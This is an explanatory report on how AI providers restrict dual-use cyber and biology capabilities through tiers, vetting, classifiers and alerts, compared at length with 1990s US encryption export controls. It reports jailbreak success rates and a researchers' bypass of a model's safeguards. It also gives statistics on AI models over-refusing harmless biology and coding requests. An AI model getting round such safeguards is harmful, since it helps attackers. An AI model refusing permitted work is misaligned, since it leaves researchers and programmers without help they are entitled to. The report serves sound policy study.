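# Tiered access, trusted-access programmes and developer alerts as controls on dual-use AI: how long such controls last

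## What the controls are and what it means for them to last

AI models can now find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and explain laboratory work on dangerous viruses. These abilities are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Model providers, the companies that train and run the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have therefore begun to control who can use these abilities. They restrict sensitive material by tier, unlock it for users they have vetted, and raise alerts when requests look dangerous.

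A hospital's security team and a criminal may send a model the same request, word for word, for a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The team wants to know whether a publicly known flaw leaves the hospital's own servers open, while the criminal wants to enter those servers and hold the patient records to ransom.

Security work is full of requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. In describing the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic says that exploit development is part of security professionals' daily work, and that its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a milder example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from someone planning to repair a program or to attack it. Biology has the same problem. In *Access Controls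 Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and argues that nobody can call the question safe or unsafe without knowing who wants the answer and why.

A filter that reads only the text will therefore either turn away the hospital or help the criminal, errors that Wybitul calls over-refusals and under-refusals. The sender can explain the purpose of the request, but the explanation is just more text, and a criminal can easily claim to work for a hospital.

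### What each control acts on

A content tier is a level of restriction that sets which kinds of content a given class of user can obtain. For cybersecurity on Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited uses, such as building ransomware; high-risk dual use; low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools already find; and benign work, such as installing patches. The hospital's exploit counts as high-risk dual use. When it published the scheme, Anthropic expected to block that whole category on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate.

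A classifier, an automatic filter that is often a smaller AI system, reads requests and answers as they pass and sorts them by risk. It can miss a dangerous request or stop a harmless one, and tuning it to make fewer errors of one kind produces more of the other. Anthropic deliberately tuned Fable 5's classifiers to stop many requests that were probably harmless, and calls these needless blocks a safety margin. A blocked request may still get an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes an arrangement called fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request instead.

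In a trusted-access programme, the provider checks who applicants are and what they intend, then gives those who pass some material or capability that it withholds from the public. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for security work; Anthropic's is called the Cyber Verification Program. The evidence comes from outside the conversation, which makes it harder to fake than a line in a prompt. Wybitul suggests commercial identity checks, at under two dollars a user, for moderately risky material, and existing professional certificates, such as government approval to handle dangerous pathogens, for the riskiest. These checks tie real names to sensitive questions, and they can shut out researchers in countries that issue no equivalent certificate. Confirming that an analyst works for a hospital also doesn't establish what the analyst will do next month or who else will use the account.

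Tiers and vetting can work together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a system in which everyone uses the same model, and the system checks a user's permissions only after it detects an attempt to reach a dual-use capability. A hospital clerk drafting letters would never trigger the check, but an analyst asking for an exploit would, and would get the answer if the provider had already approved the account.

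A developer alert is a notice that a request or a user looks dangerous, and it can be sent during the activity or afterwards. It responds to the pattern of use, which a content tier or an identity check might miss. For example, forty requests for exploits in one night, each aimed at a different hospital, are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single request.

The "developer" in "developer alerts" can mean the model provider, whose own reviewers receive the notice, or the application developer, a company or person who builds a product on a provider's model and has end users of their own. The application developer's software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). A nurse who types a question into a hospital's scheduling software may therefore be using OpenAI's model without ever having dealt with OpenAI. The provider sees the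 traffic but may not know who the nurse is, and the application developer, who does know, may not be aware that anything in the traffic looked dangerous.

Alerts can close some of that gap. When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails the organisation a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. An application developer can attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for one end user without naming them, so that OpenAI can block that user without cutting off the developer's other customers. An alert is only a ground for suspicion, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges that its monitoring will sometimes flag legitimate research and defensive work.

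### Released files and served answers

These controls work only while users must go through the provider to use the model. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The provider can publish this file, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Or the provider can keep the file on its own computers and answer users' requests through an API or a website.

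Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes a model as both information and a tool. A developer who hands over the information cannot take it back or be sure that recipients will keep it to themselves. Recipients can also alter it, for instance by retraining the model until its safeguards are gone. If the developer instead keeps the model and serves only its answers, people can use the tool without having the information. The developer can then make users log in, monitor what they do, limit how much they ask for, ban those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

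Shevlane doubts that a provider can publish practical know-how and hold back only the dangerous part, because a user who knows enough to use it well generally knows enough to misuse it. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it or found a substitute for the missing code online and got a working chatbot.

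A provider can switch off a served model for everyone, which no company or government could do with a file that thousands of people had already downloaded. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

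That power is also the main objection to serving. Serving lets a company with commercial interests, or a government that can give the company orders, decide who may use a technology. Shevlane accepts this worry and proposes that governments or independent bodies set rules on access. He does not think wider release would solve the problem, because people who download a model can use it freely but have no say in how others use it.

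Serving also has a technical limit, because the provider can't control an answer after it leaves the provider's computers. Once the hospital's analyst has the exploit, the analyst can lose it, sell it or post it online. The provider can still control whether its model produces another.

### How a restriction ends

A restriction's durability is how long it keeps the restricted thing from the people it is meant to exclude. It depends heavily on who those people are, since a barrier that stops a teenager for ten years may stop a foreign intelligence service for ten weeks. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the US Department of Defense, made an early and influential guess that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average. The task force, whose members included the physicist Edward Teller, advised against counting on more than one year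 for anything vital. Both figures were the judgement of experienced insiders and were not based on a systematic count.

Sometimes a control ends because someone with legitimate access leaks the material through malice, pressure or carelessness. The task force recalled how quickly the Soviet Union learned of American wartime work on nuclear weapons, despite very high secrecy. It also thought that tight classification stops being realistic once a weapon is in service and many people know about it. Trusted-access programmes face a similar problem, because admitting more hospitals protects more of them but also increases the number of people who might leak.

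Outsiders can evade the controls without an insider's help by using false documents, a borrowed account or a jailbreak, which is an unusual way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

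Evasion can be partial, however, and a provider can often repair the safeguards on a model it serves, which it cannot do for a leaked model file. The export controls of June 2026 followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

A restriction can also fail without anyone getting past it, if much the same capability or information becomes available from an unrestricted source. The Defense Science Board's task force observed that neither British nor Chinese scientists took long to develop hydrogen weapons, although both the United States and the Soviet Union had gone to great lengths to protect the secret. Anthropic gives a software example, Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. An attacker who tricked a model into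 finding the flaw just before then would have gained something no other tool could supply. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same trick would gain the attacker nothing, even though the model's behaviour would be identical.

The same question about substitutes applies to the Amazon report. Every other model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.7, could produce the one exploit in the report. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it had a product to get back on the market. But if the result is right, the control was restricting access to something people could already get from other models. A provider acting alone can do little about this, especially when open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, as the *International AI Safety Report* estimated in late 2025.

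Lastly, the authority that imposed a restriction can withdraw it. The US government did so in stages in June 2026. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It then lifted the controls on both models. An authority may withdraw a restriction because the danger has passed, because it has found a better safeguard, or merely because the restriction has become too hard to defend. To reduce officials' discretion, the Defense Science Board's task force proposed that every classified document carry a date for its automatic release, usually one to five years away, which officials could extend only on clear evidence of need.

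The task force wanted deadlines because a control can outlive its purpose and go on doing harm. It argued that secrecy may keep information from friends more effectively than from enemies, since law-abiding colleagues respect restrictions that a determined adversary usually gets around. It credited the 1946 decision to release wartime research with greatly widening the American lead in microwave electronics and computing. Critics of the export rules on encryption later made a similar complaint. The task force still thought it essential to restrict information about major weaknesses in systems already in use, particularly until a remedy was complete, but added that the restriction must not keep people from recognising or fixing the problem.

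AI controls impose this kind of burden from the first day. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Programmers have these requests blocked whether or not the classifier still keeps anything from an attacker.

### Two tests

A control's success depends both on how long it keeps a capability from the people it is meant to exclude and on whether anyone uses that time to prepare. If a provider withholds an exploit for a month and hospitals install the patch in that month, the control has succeeded even if the exploit is widely available by the fifth week. Hospitals that do nothing while the exploit is withheld for a year are as exposed afterwards as they were before.

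The case for the second test comes largely from Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast once someone has reached it. Within a couple of years, an ability that required a world-class computing cluster often requires only a gaming chip in a laptop. A policy aimed at the most advanced models can therefore concentrate on a few very large projects. A policy meant to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of the wrong hands requires monitoring more and more people and becomes less and less effective. Toner calls the time before such an ability becomes widespread an adaptation buffer. She thinks the urgent task is to use that time to prepare, for example by helping operators of critical infrastructure rework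 their security or by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Toner argues against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Their disagreement is narrower than it looks, since she favours limited delays because they lengthen the buffer, and rejects only the hope of making them permanent. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limits on the spread of AI become less feasible as developers multiply, and that such limits obstruct beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

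The weak point in this reasoning is that adaptation may take longer than the buffer lasts. Toner admits that progress could be too fast or the defences too hard to build, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. In such cases the first test matters more, because a restriction that fails early leaves no time to adapt.

Neither test is easy to apply. People who get round a restriction seldom announce it, so a lack of known breaches is only modest evidence that it held. To show that the time was well used, we need evidence that defenders did something they would not have done anyway. For example, an embargo is a period in which those told of a flaw keep it secret while a fix is prepared. A hospital that patched its servers during an embargo might have patched them just as quickly without one.

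## Weak encryption for export and strong encryption at home

For about fifty years the United States used export rules to slow the spread of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption is dual-use because it can hide a bank's payments from thieves or a hostile government's orders from American intelligence. By the 1990s the rules divided customers into tiers, roughly as AI companies now do with their users. Most foreign buyers could easily get only weak encryption. Banks and some other approved customers could get strong encryption, and people inside the United States could legally use whatever they liked. The government abandoned most of these limits in January 2000, but some of the damage they caused was discovered only fifteen years later.

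### Encryption as a munition

Until late 1996 the State Department treated most encryption products as munitions under the law on weapons exports. To sell one abroad, a company generally needed a licence for the particular product and customer. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that this hurt ordinary commerce because approval could take months, and software companies often sold through resellers and did not know the final buyer. Both were critics of the rules, and Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography, which is used to secure online payments.

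The Commerce Department controlled exports of goods with both civilian and military uses less strictly than the State Department controlled the items it licensed. The law required Commerce officials to consider whether foreigners could buy nearly the same product elsewhere. State Department officials could ignore that question, so an exporter could not count on getting a licence by showing that a substitute was already on sale abroad. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress had requested from an expert committee, describes this difference.

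In 1992 the software industry reached a deal with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. Mass-market programs could move to the Commerce Department's system if they used one of two approved encryption methods, RC2 or RC4, with keys of no more than 40 bits. The committee looked for an analysis that justified the 40-bit limit, found none, and thought the limit was most likely a political compromise.

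Other exemptions depended on the use or the customer. Companies could export encryption of any strength in products meant only for banking or money transactions. Products that only checked a user's identity, or showed that nobody had altered a file, were also exempt from the munitions rules. Officials usually approved stronger encryption for foreign offices under American control, though they never wrote this practice into the regulations.

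Such categories left gaps. The committee heard that intruders had broken into a multinational company's customer-support office in China and apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the informal exemption for American-controlled offices did not easily cover the site because a Chinese company owned it.

### What key length means

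A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. A 40-bit key can take 2^40 values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles that number. If the encryption method has no other weakness, an attacker must try one key after another until the message makes sense, which is called a brute-force attack. On average, the attacker finds the right key after trying half of them.

In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, tested about 28 million keys a second on about 250 idle workstations. Trying every 40-bit key at that speed takes 2^40 ÷ 28,000,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data, has 56-bit keys. The extra 16 bits multiply the work by 2^16, or 65,536, so the same machines would need about 82 years to try every DES key. For a 128-bit key they would need about 4 × 10^23 years.

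A computer encrypts a message with a 128-bit key about as quickly as with a 40-bit one. Diffie and Landau describe customers who saw no reason to accept shorter keys, even when the rest of their security was too poor for the longer keys to make a difference.

### Tiers inside the product

The boxed version of Netscape Navigator, a leading web browser of the time, was sold in the United States and Canada and supported 128-bit keys. The downloadable version, which was also available abroad, was limited to 40-bit keys. Most American users downloaded the browser because it was more convenient, and so got the weak encryption intended for export. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not.

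Later export browsers contained strong encryption but switched it on only for websites with a special type of certificate, the digital document that proves a site's identity. At first only financial institutions could get one, so a customer in Madrid could have 128-bit protection while checking a bank balance but only 40-bit protection while buying a book. In 1999 online merchants, healthcare organisations and insurers also became eligible.

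Lotus Notes, a program for sharing messages and documents within a company, used another compromise. Its export version gave the US government part of each key in advance, so the government had to search only for the missing part, while a thief had to search for the whole key.

No law required companies to weaken the products they sold at home, but many did because about half of their sales were abroad and a second version was expensive to market and support. Diffie and Landau add that a stronger domestic version would have shown foreign customers that they were getting an inferior product. The export rules also discouraged security features that they did not restrict. One company told the committee that it had removed all cryptography from a product, including functions for checking users' identities, because it expected trouble getting export approval.

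### Breaking the export keys

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney posted a recording of an encrypted Netscape session online and challenged readers to decode it. The session contained an order form with a made-up name and address. Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, searched for the 40-bit key with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. He found it after eight days, when he had tried just over half the possible keys.

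Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, records that a second team broke the same challenge at almost the same time as Doligez. When Finney posted another challenge in August, about 200 people working together solved it in under 32 hours. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) repeated Doligez's break in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer. The computer's maker put the cost of breaking a session at $584, whereas Netscape had estimated at least $10,000.

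Then RSA Data Security, the company behind RC2 and RC4, offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. Goldberg (1997) announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had found the 40-bit key three and a half hours after the contest opened. The decoded message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." His search ran about 33 times as fast as Doligez's had eighteen months earlier, enough to offset about five extra bits of key length. Much of the gain came from using more and better machines, but Goldberg noted that students and employees at many large institutions had access to similar computing power.

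Volunteers also attacked the 56-bit DES, and in 1997 they found a key in about 90 days, with as many as 14,000 machines working in a single day. Another group took 39 days in early 1998. In July that year the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, found a key in 56 hours with one purpose-built machine that tested 88 billion keys a second. EFF had built it in less than a year for less than $250,000, to refute officials who said that breaking DES would take months on networks of computers worth millions of dollars. It published the design as a printed book because the export rules might have made it a crime to put the same pages on the internet.

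The table shows how long it would take to try every key at three of these speeds. It treats all methods as equally quick to test, which is only roughly true.

| Machine and speed | 40 bits | 56 bits | 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics computer, 1996: 830,000 keys a second | 15 days | 2,750 years | 10^25 years |
| Goldberg's workstations, 1997: 28 million a second | 11 hours | 82 years | 4 × 10^23 years |
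| EFF's machine, 1998: 88 billion a second | 12 seconds | 9 days | 10^20 years |

In January 1999 the EFF machine and a worldwide network of volunteers' computers found another DES key in about 22 hours. EFF (1999) reported a combined speed of more than 240 billion keys a second. This was probably near the peak, since Clayton puts the average at 199 billion.

None of these breaks gave foreigners strong encryption, so in a narrow sense they left the export control intact. But they ended the compromise behind the 40-bit limit, which made sense only if the NSA could search the keys and ordinary criminals could not. It is hard to say how large the NSA's advantage was at the start. Diffie and Landau write that in 1992 a personal computer could crack a 40-bit message in a month or so. That looks too fast, because at the average speed of Doligez's machines three years later, one computer would have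 needed about five years to try every key. But by 1996 leading cryptographers had concluded that 40-bit systems "offer virtually no protection" against brute force, according to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997).

### How strong encryption spread anyway

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email security program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. By the mid-1990s it was available all over the world. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without giving a reason. MIT's university press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan back into a computer file. The government did not challenge the book and maintained that it controlled source code only in electronic form.

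Foreign companies also sold encryption. Trusted Information Systems, an American security firm, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by the end of March 1996. It thought the foreign products were about as good as the American ones, though it had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it had brochures for. The National Research Council's committee read only the brochures and manuals and still found serious weaknesses in several foreign products, including a British one that accepted a single-character key. But the committee had no reason to think that American security products were better on average.

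There were also legal ways round the rules. An American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign company, which could then add encryption and resell it. Add-on software restored full-strength encryption to browsers weakened for export. Programs with published source code were even harder to control, because programmers abroad could easily add encryption to them and, as with open-weight AI models, nobody could recall the copies.

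The committee concluded that export controls could slow the spread of encryption products but could not contain the knowledge behind them. It advised the government to let companies export DES easily and to gradually relax the remaining controls without eliminating them. It also judged that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that the public could debate the policy properly without seeing classified material. Many critics of the government had expected the committee to take the government's side, because its chair, Kenneth Dam, had served in the State Department under President Reagan and thirteen of its sixteen members held security clearances. The Clinton administration did not immediately act on the committee's advice.

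A court case also threatened the rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code of a new encryption method electronically. He argued that requiring a licence for this violated his right to free speech. He won in a federal district court and again, in 1999, before an appeals court panel, but the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government issued new rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. His victories therefore never settled whether the government may control the publication of source code.

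The government relaxed its export controls in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. During 1997 and 1998 companies could export DES fairly freely if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain users' keys. In September 1998, two months after EFF's machine broke DES in 56 hours, officials relaxed the rules on 56-bit products generally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, this was also a retreat from the key-recovery requirements.

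By September 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. Vice President Al Gore, then running for president, announced that the administration would make similar changes itself. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, companies could sell widely available products of any key length to most customers abroad after a single government review. Publishers of open source code only had to notify the government. Officials kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for protecting large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. When the European Union freed its trade in encryption that June, the United States matched the change within weeks.

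Diffie and Landau attribute the reversal to several pressures. Online commerce needed encryption, open source software was hard to control, and the armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial products, which had to be secure. The public breaks probably helped. One engineer recalled in *On 40-bit encryption* (2014) that the breaks gave technical staff simple proof to show their managers and companies something to take to the government.

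### The weak modes that stayed behind

When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the two first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s engineers added weak "export-grade" methods so that exported software could make these connections too. After January 2000 almost nobody needed them, but many website operators left them switched on. This seemed harmless, because an up-to-date browser would not ask for them.

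In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploited bugs in several major browsers, including Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome. Someone able to intercept a connection could force it to use an export-grade key, break the key, and then read or alter the traffic between the user and the site. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that more than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted such keys.

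These were public-key methods, for which the old rules had allowed keys of up to 512 bits. Such keys are far weaker than their length suggests, because an attacker can exploit their mathematical structure instead of trying every value. Clayton reports that by 2001 researchers had broken a 512-bit key of the type involved in FREAK after several months, using 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer.

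The Logjam attack followed in May 2015. It exploited a flaw in the rules for setting up secure connections, so it affected every modern browser. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) reports that 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number to agree on keys. After a week of preparatory computing for one prime, the researchers could break an individual connection that used it in about a minute.

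The third attack, DROWN, became public in March 2016. It used an obsolete protocol from the 1990s, with its 40-bit export keys, to attack modern connections that used strong encryption. A server could be exposed just because it shared a key with an old mail server. In *DROWN*, Nimrod Aviram and colleagues decrypted a modern connection in under eight hours on rented computers for $440.

The shares of web servers open to each attack when it became public were:

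| Attack | Million most popular sites | Servers with browser-trusted certificates | All secure web servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| Logjam | 8.4% | 3.4% | no figure |
| DROWN | 25% | 22% | 33% |

These figures count vulnerable servers, and attackers may have exploited far fewer. The DROWN researchers knew of no use of the attack before the announcement. The export-grade methods would not have existed without the export rules, but the rules weren't the only cause of the problem. FREAK also needed browser bugs, DROWN was worse because operators reused keys, and engineers had left the old methods in place for fifteen years.

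Websites fixed the FREAK flaw at uneven rates. Within about a week of its announcement, the share of servers with trusted certificates that were vulnerable fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent, perhaps because large hosting companies each fixed many servers at once. Among the million most popular sites, the vulnerable share fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent. On 10 March 2015 the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission still accepted export-grade keys.

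### What the delay achieved

The government had a better case than the broken keys suggest, because its officials wanted to delay strong encryption and did not expect to stop it for good. Senior intelligence officials told the committee that their ability to read foreign communications would inevitably shrink in the long run. The policy should therefore be judged first by how much delay it achieved.

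The export rules seem to have been quite effective, at least among ordinary users. In 1996 much of the world's intercepted traffic was still unencrypted. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies offered everyday software with built-in encryption. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose program that had it. Companies and individuals abroad could download a separate encryption program, but most people don't look for one. The rules mainly affected people who would have used strong encryption if it had been on by default.

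Diffie and Landau explain why this mattered to the NSA. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to pick out the messages worth recording. An encrypted message is easy to pick out when few people encrypt, but when many do, even with weak keys, the equipment fills up with messages that analysts cannot read immediately. Both opposed the controls, but they conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

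The main reason for doubt is that Americans rarely used encryption either, although no law stopped them. Perhaps people everywhere cared little about security. The committee thought indifference and the export rules probably both played a part. But the comparison with the United States is weak, because the rules had also weakened the products sold there. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products inside the country.

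The delay was much shorter, or non-existent, for the people intelligence agencies most wanted to listen to. Major powers designed their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable, and anyone determined enough could use PGP. There is no public record of how much valuable intelligence the agencies still gained from everyone else.

The agencies have a mixed record on the second test, whether anyone used the time to prepare. In 1993 the government proposed an 80-bit replacement for DES, called Clipper, with a built-in way for officials to recover the keys. Hardly anyone adopted it, and the key-recovery scheme of 1997 failed too. A 1994 law that made telephone companies build wiretapping into their networks was more successful. The NSA may also have found new ways to read strong encryption. Adrian and colleagues think that leaked documents about its attacks on private company networks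 are consistent with its having broken a widely shared 1024-bit prime. Even if it did, it might have done so just as soon without the export rules.

The delay mostly hurt the public, because foreign companies and many Americans were waiting for encryption to protect them. Banks were exempt, but other businesses sent orders, contracts and customer records under keys that a student could break in an afternoon, or with no encryption at all. The committee could not reliably estimate the cost of the restrictions. Its estimates of the affected market ranged from several hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions.

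## How AI companies restrict sensitive answers by tier

Later export browsers contained strong encryption but switched it on only for approved websites. Anthropic now offers its strongest AI models in a similar way. On 9 June 2026 it released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, has filters that keep it from helping with much of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic at first reserved Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also a single model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

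Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, gives an idea of how much capability the filters withhold. Anthropic gave several models known crashes in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences left out, and asked them to turn the crashes into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of 250 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that took over when Fable 5's filters stopped a request, succeeded in 8.8 per cent.

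### One request through the filters

Suppose the hospital's security analyst asks Fable 5 for an exploit for a publicly known flaw. A detector called a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate language model that uses the probe's result when deciding whether to block the conversation.

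To train the cyber classifier, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It repeatedly added new attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model works through in many steps by itself, because it expects widespread abuse to come from them.

The filters may check much more than the analyst's latest message, so they can react to text the analyst never typed. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, newer models with similar filters, the checks also cover files, search results and the model's stored memory, as the German security blogger Sebastian van de Meer explains in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

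A classifier assigns each flagged request a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. It also places cybersecurity requests on Anthropic's four-level scale, from prohibited to benign. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the level determines whether the system allows, monitors or blocks the request.

The analyst's exploit counts as high-risk dual use, so Fable 5 does not answer. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 takes over and the analyst sees a notice about the switch. API requests are refused by default, but developers can turn on the automatic handover. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the rest of the conversation then stays with Opus 4.8, the weaker model, because the flagged text remains in the history and would set off the filter again. If the filter acts halfway through an answer, Opus 4.8 can continue from where Fable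 5 stopped.

Anthropic considers the handover a far better experience than a plain refusal, but it may not help the analyst much. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that those models also block exploitation work by default, unless the user's organisation has joined the Cyber Verification Program. The handover mainly helps people whose harmless requests looked suspicious.

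Before the launch, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The testers found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short first round of tests.

### How many sessions fall back

At the launch, Anthropic reported that the filters were triggered, on average, in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. This is not an error rate, because a session can contain many requests and the figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, met the filters more often when it tried Fable 5 before its release, recording a handover on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

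In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. The next version, Fable 5.1, had fewer false blocks than Fable 5 at launch. Its filters were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, and Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. On one test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent with its filters on, against 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

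Averaging the effect of restrictions over all users obscures how much they affect specialists. Most people never ask an AI model about viruses or exploits, but a virologist may use one mainly to ask about viruses. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so virologists could hardly use it for work.

### Where the lines run

Anthropic accepts that every security skill can help both defenders and attackers. It prohibits skills that help attackers far more than defenders, and some that defenders use regularly but could cause very great harm. For example, security teams may test whether an intruder could evade antivirus software or copy data out of a network, but Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block help with both. Anthropic's test for Opus and Sonnet is simpler. According to their help page, it prohibits activities that are "almost always used maliciously".

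The line between high-risk and low-risk dual use depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Finding a software flaw counts as high-risk only if other widely available models cannot easily find it. As those models improve, the same request can move into a less restricted category. This makes classification difficult, because the classifier may have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

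In biology, harmless and harmful work often share the same steps. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company therefore began by blocking almost everything and then made exceptions. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules on what to block and allow. They asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on the new rules.

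After the August update, Fable 5 could answer many more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### An outside test of the lines in biology

Anthropic draws these lines itself and measures its own mistakes. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) provide an outside comparison in *BioTIER*. Most of them work at SecureBio, which tries to prevent the misuse of biology. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review. The questions fall into three sets.

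| Set | Examples | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens; judging whether an engineered organism could cause a pandemic | 249 | No ordinary user; some biosecurity testers after extra vetting |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | General methods of engineering viruses; measuring amounts of a pathogen | 149 | Verified researchers |
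| Related Biology | Ordinary biology; basic questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

The team asked each of 52 models every question ten times, without trying to bypass their safeguards. Three smaller models then voted on whether each reply contained the substance of the requested information.

Refusal rates for the two riskier sets together ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every open-weight model refused less than half. Opus 4.8 refused about 95 per cent, so it would probably also have refused a dangerous biology question handed over from Fable 5.

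The strictest models also refused harmless questions most often. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of the Related Biology set, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent and Opus 4.7 78.7 per cent. Ordinary users would see fewer false refusals, because the specialists deliberately wrote many of the harmless questions to be close to the boundary with harmful ones, and the false refusals were concentrated among those questions.

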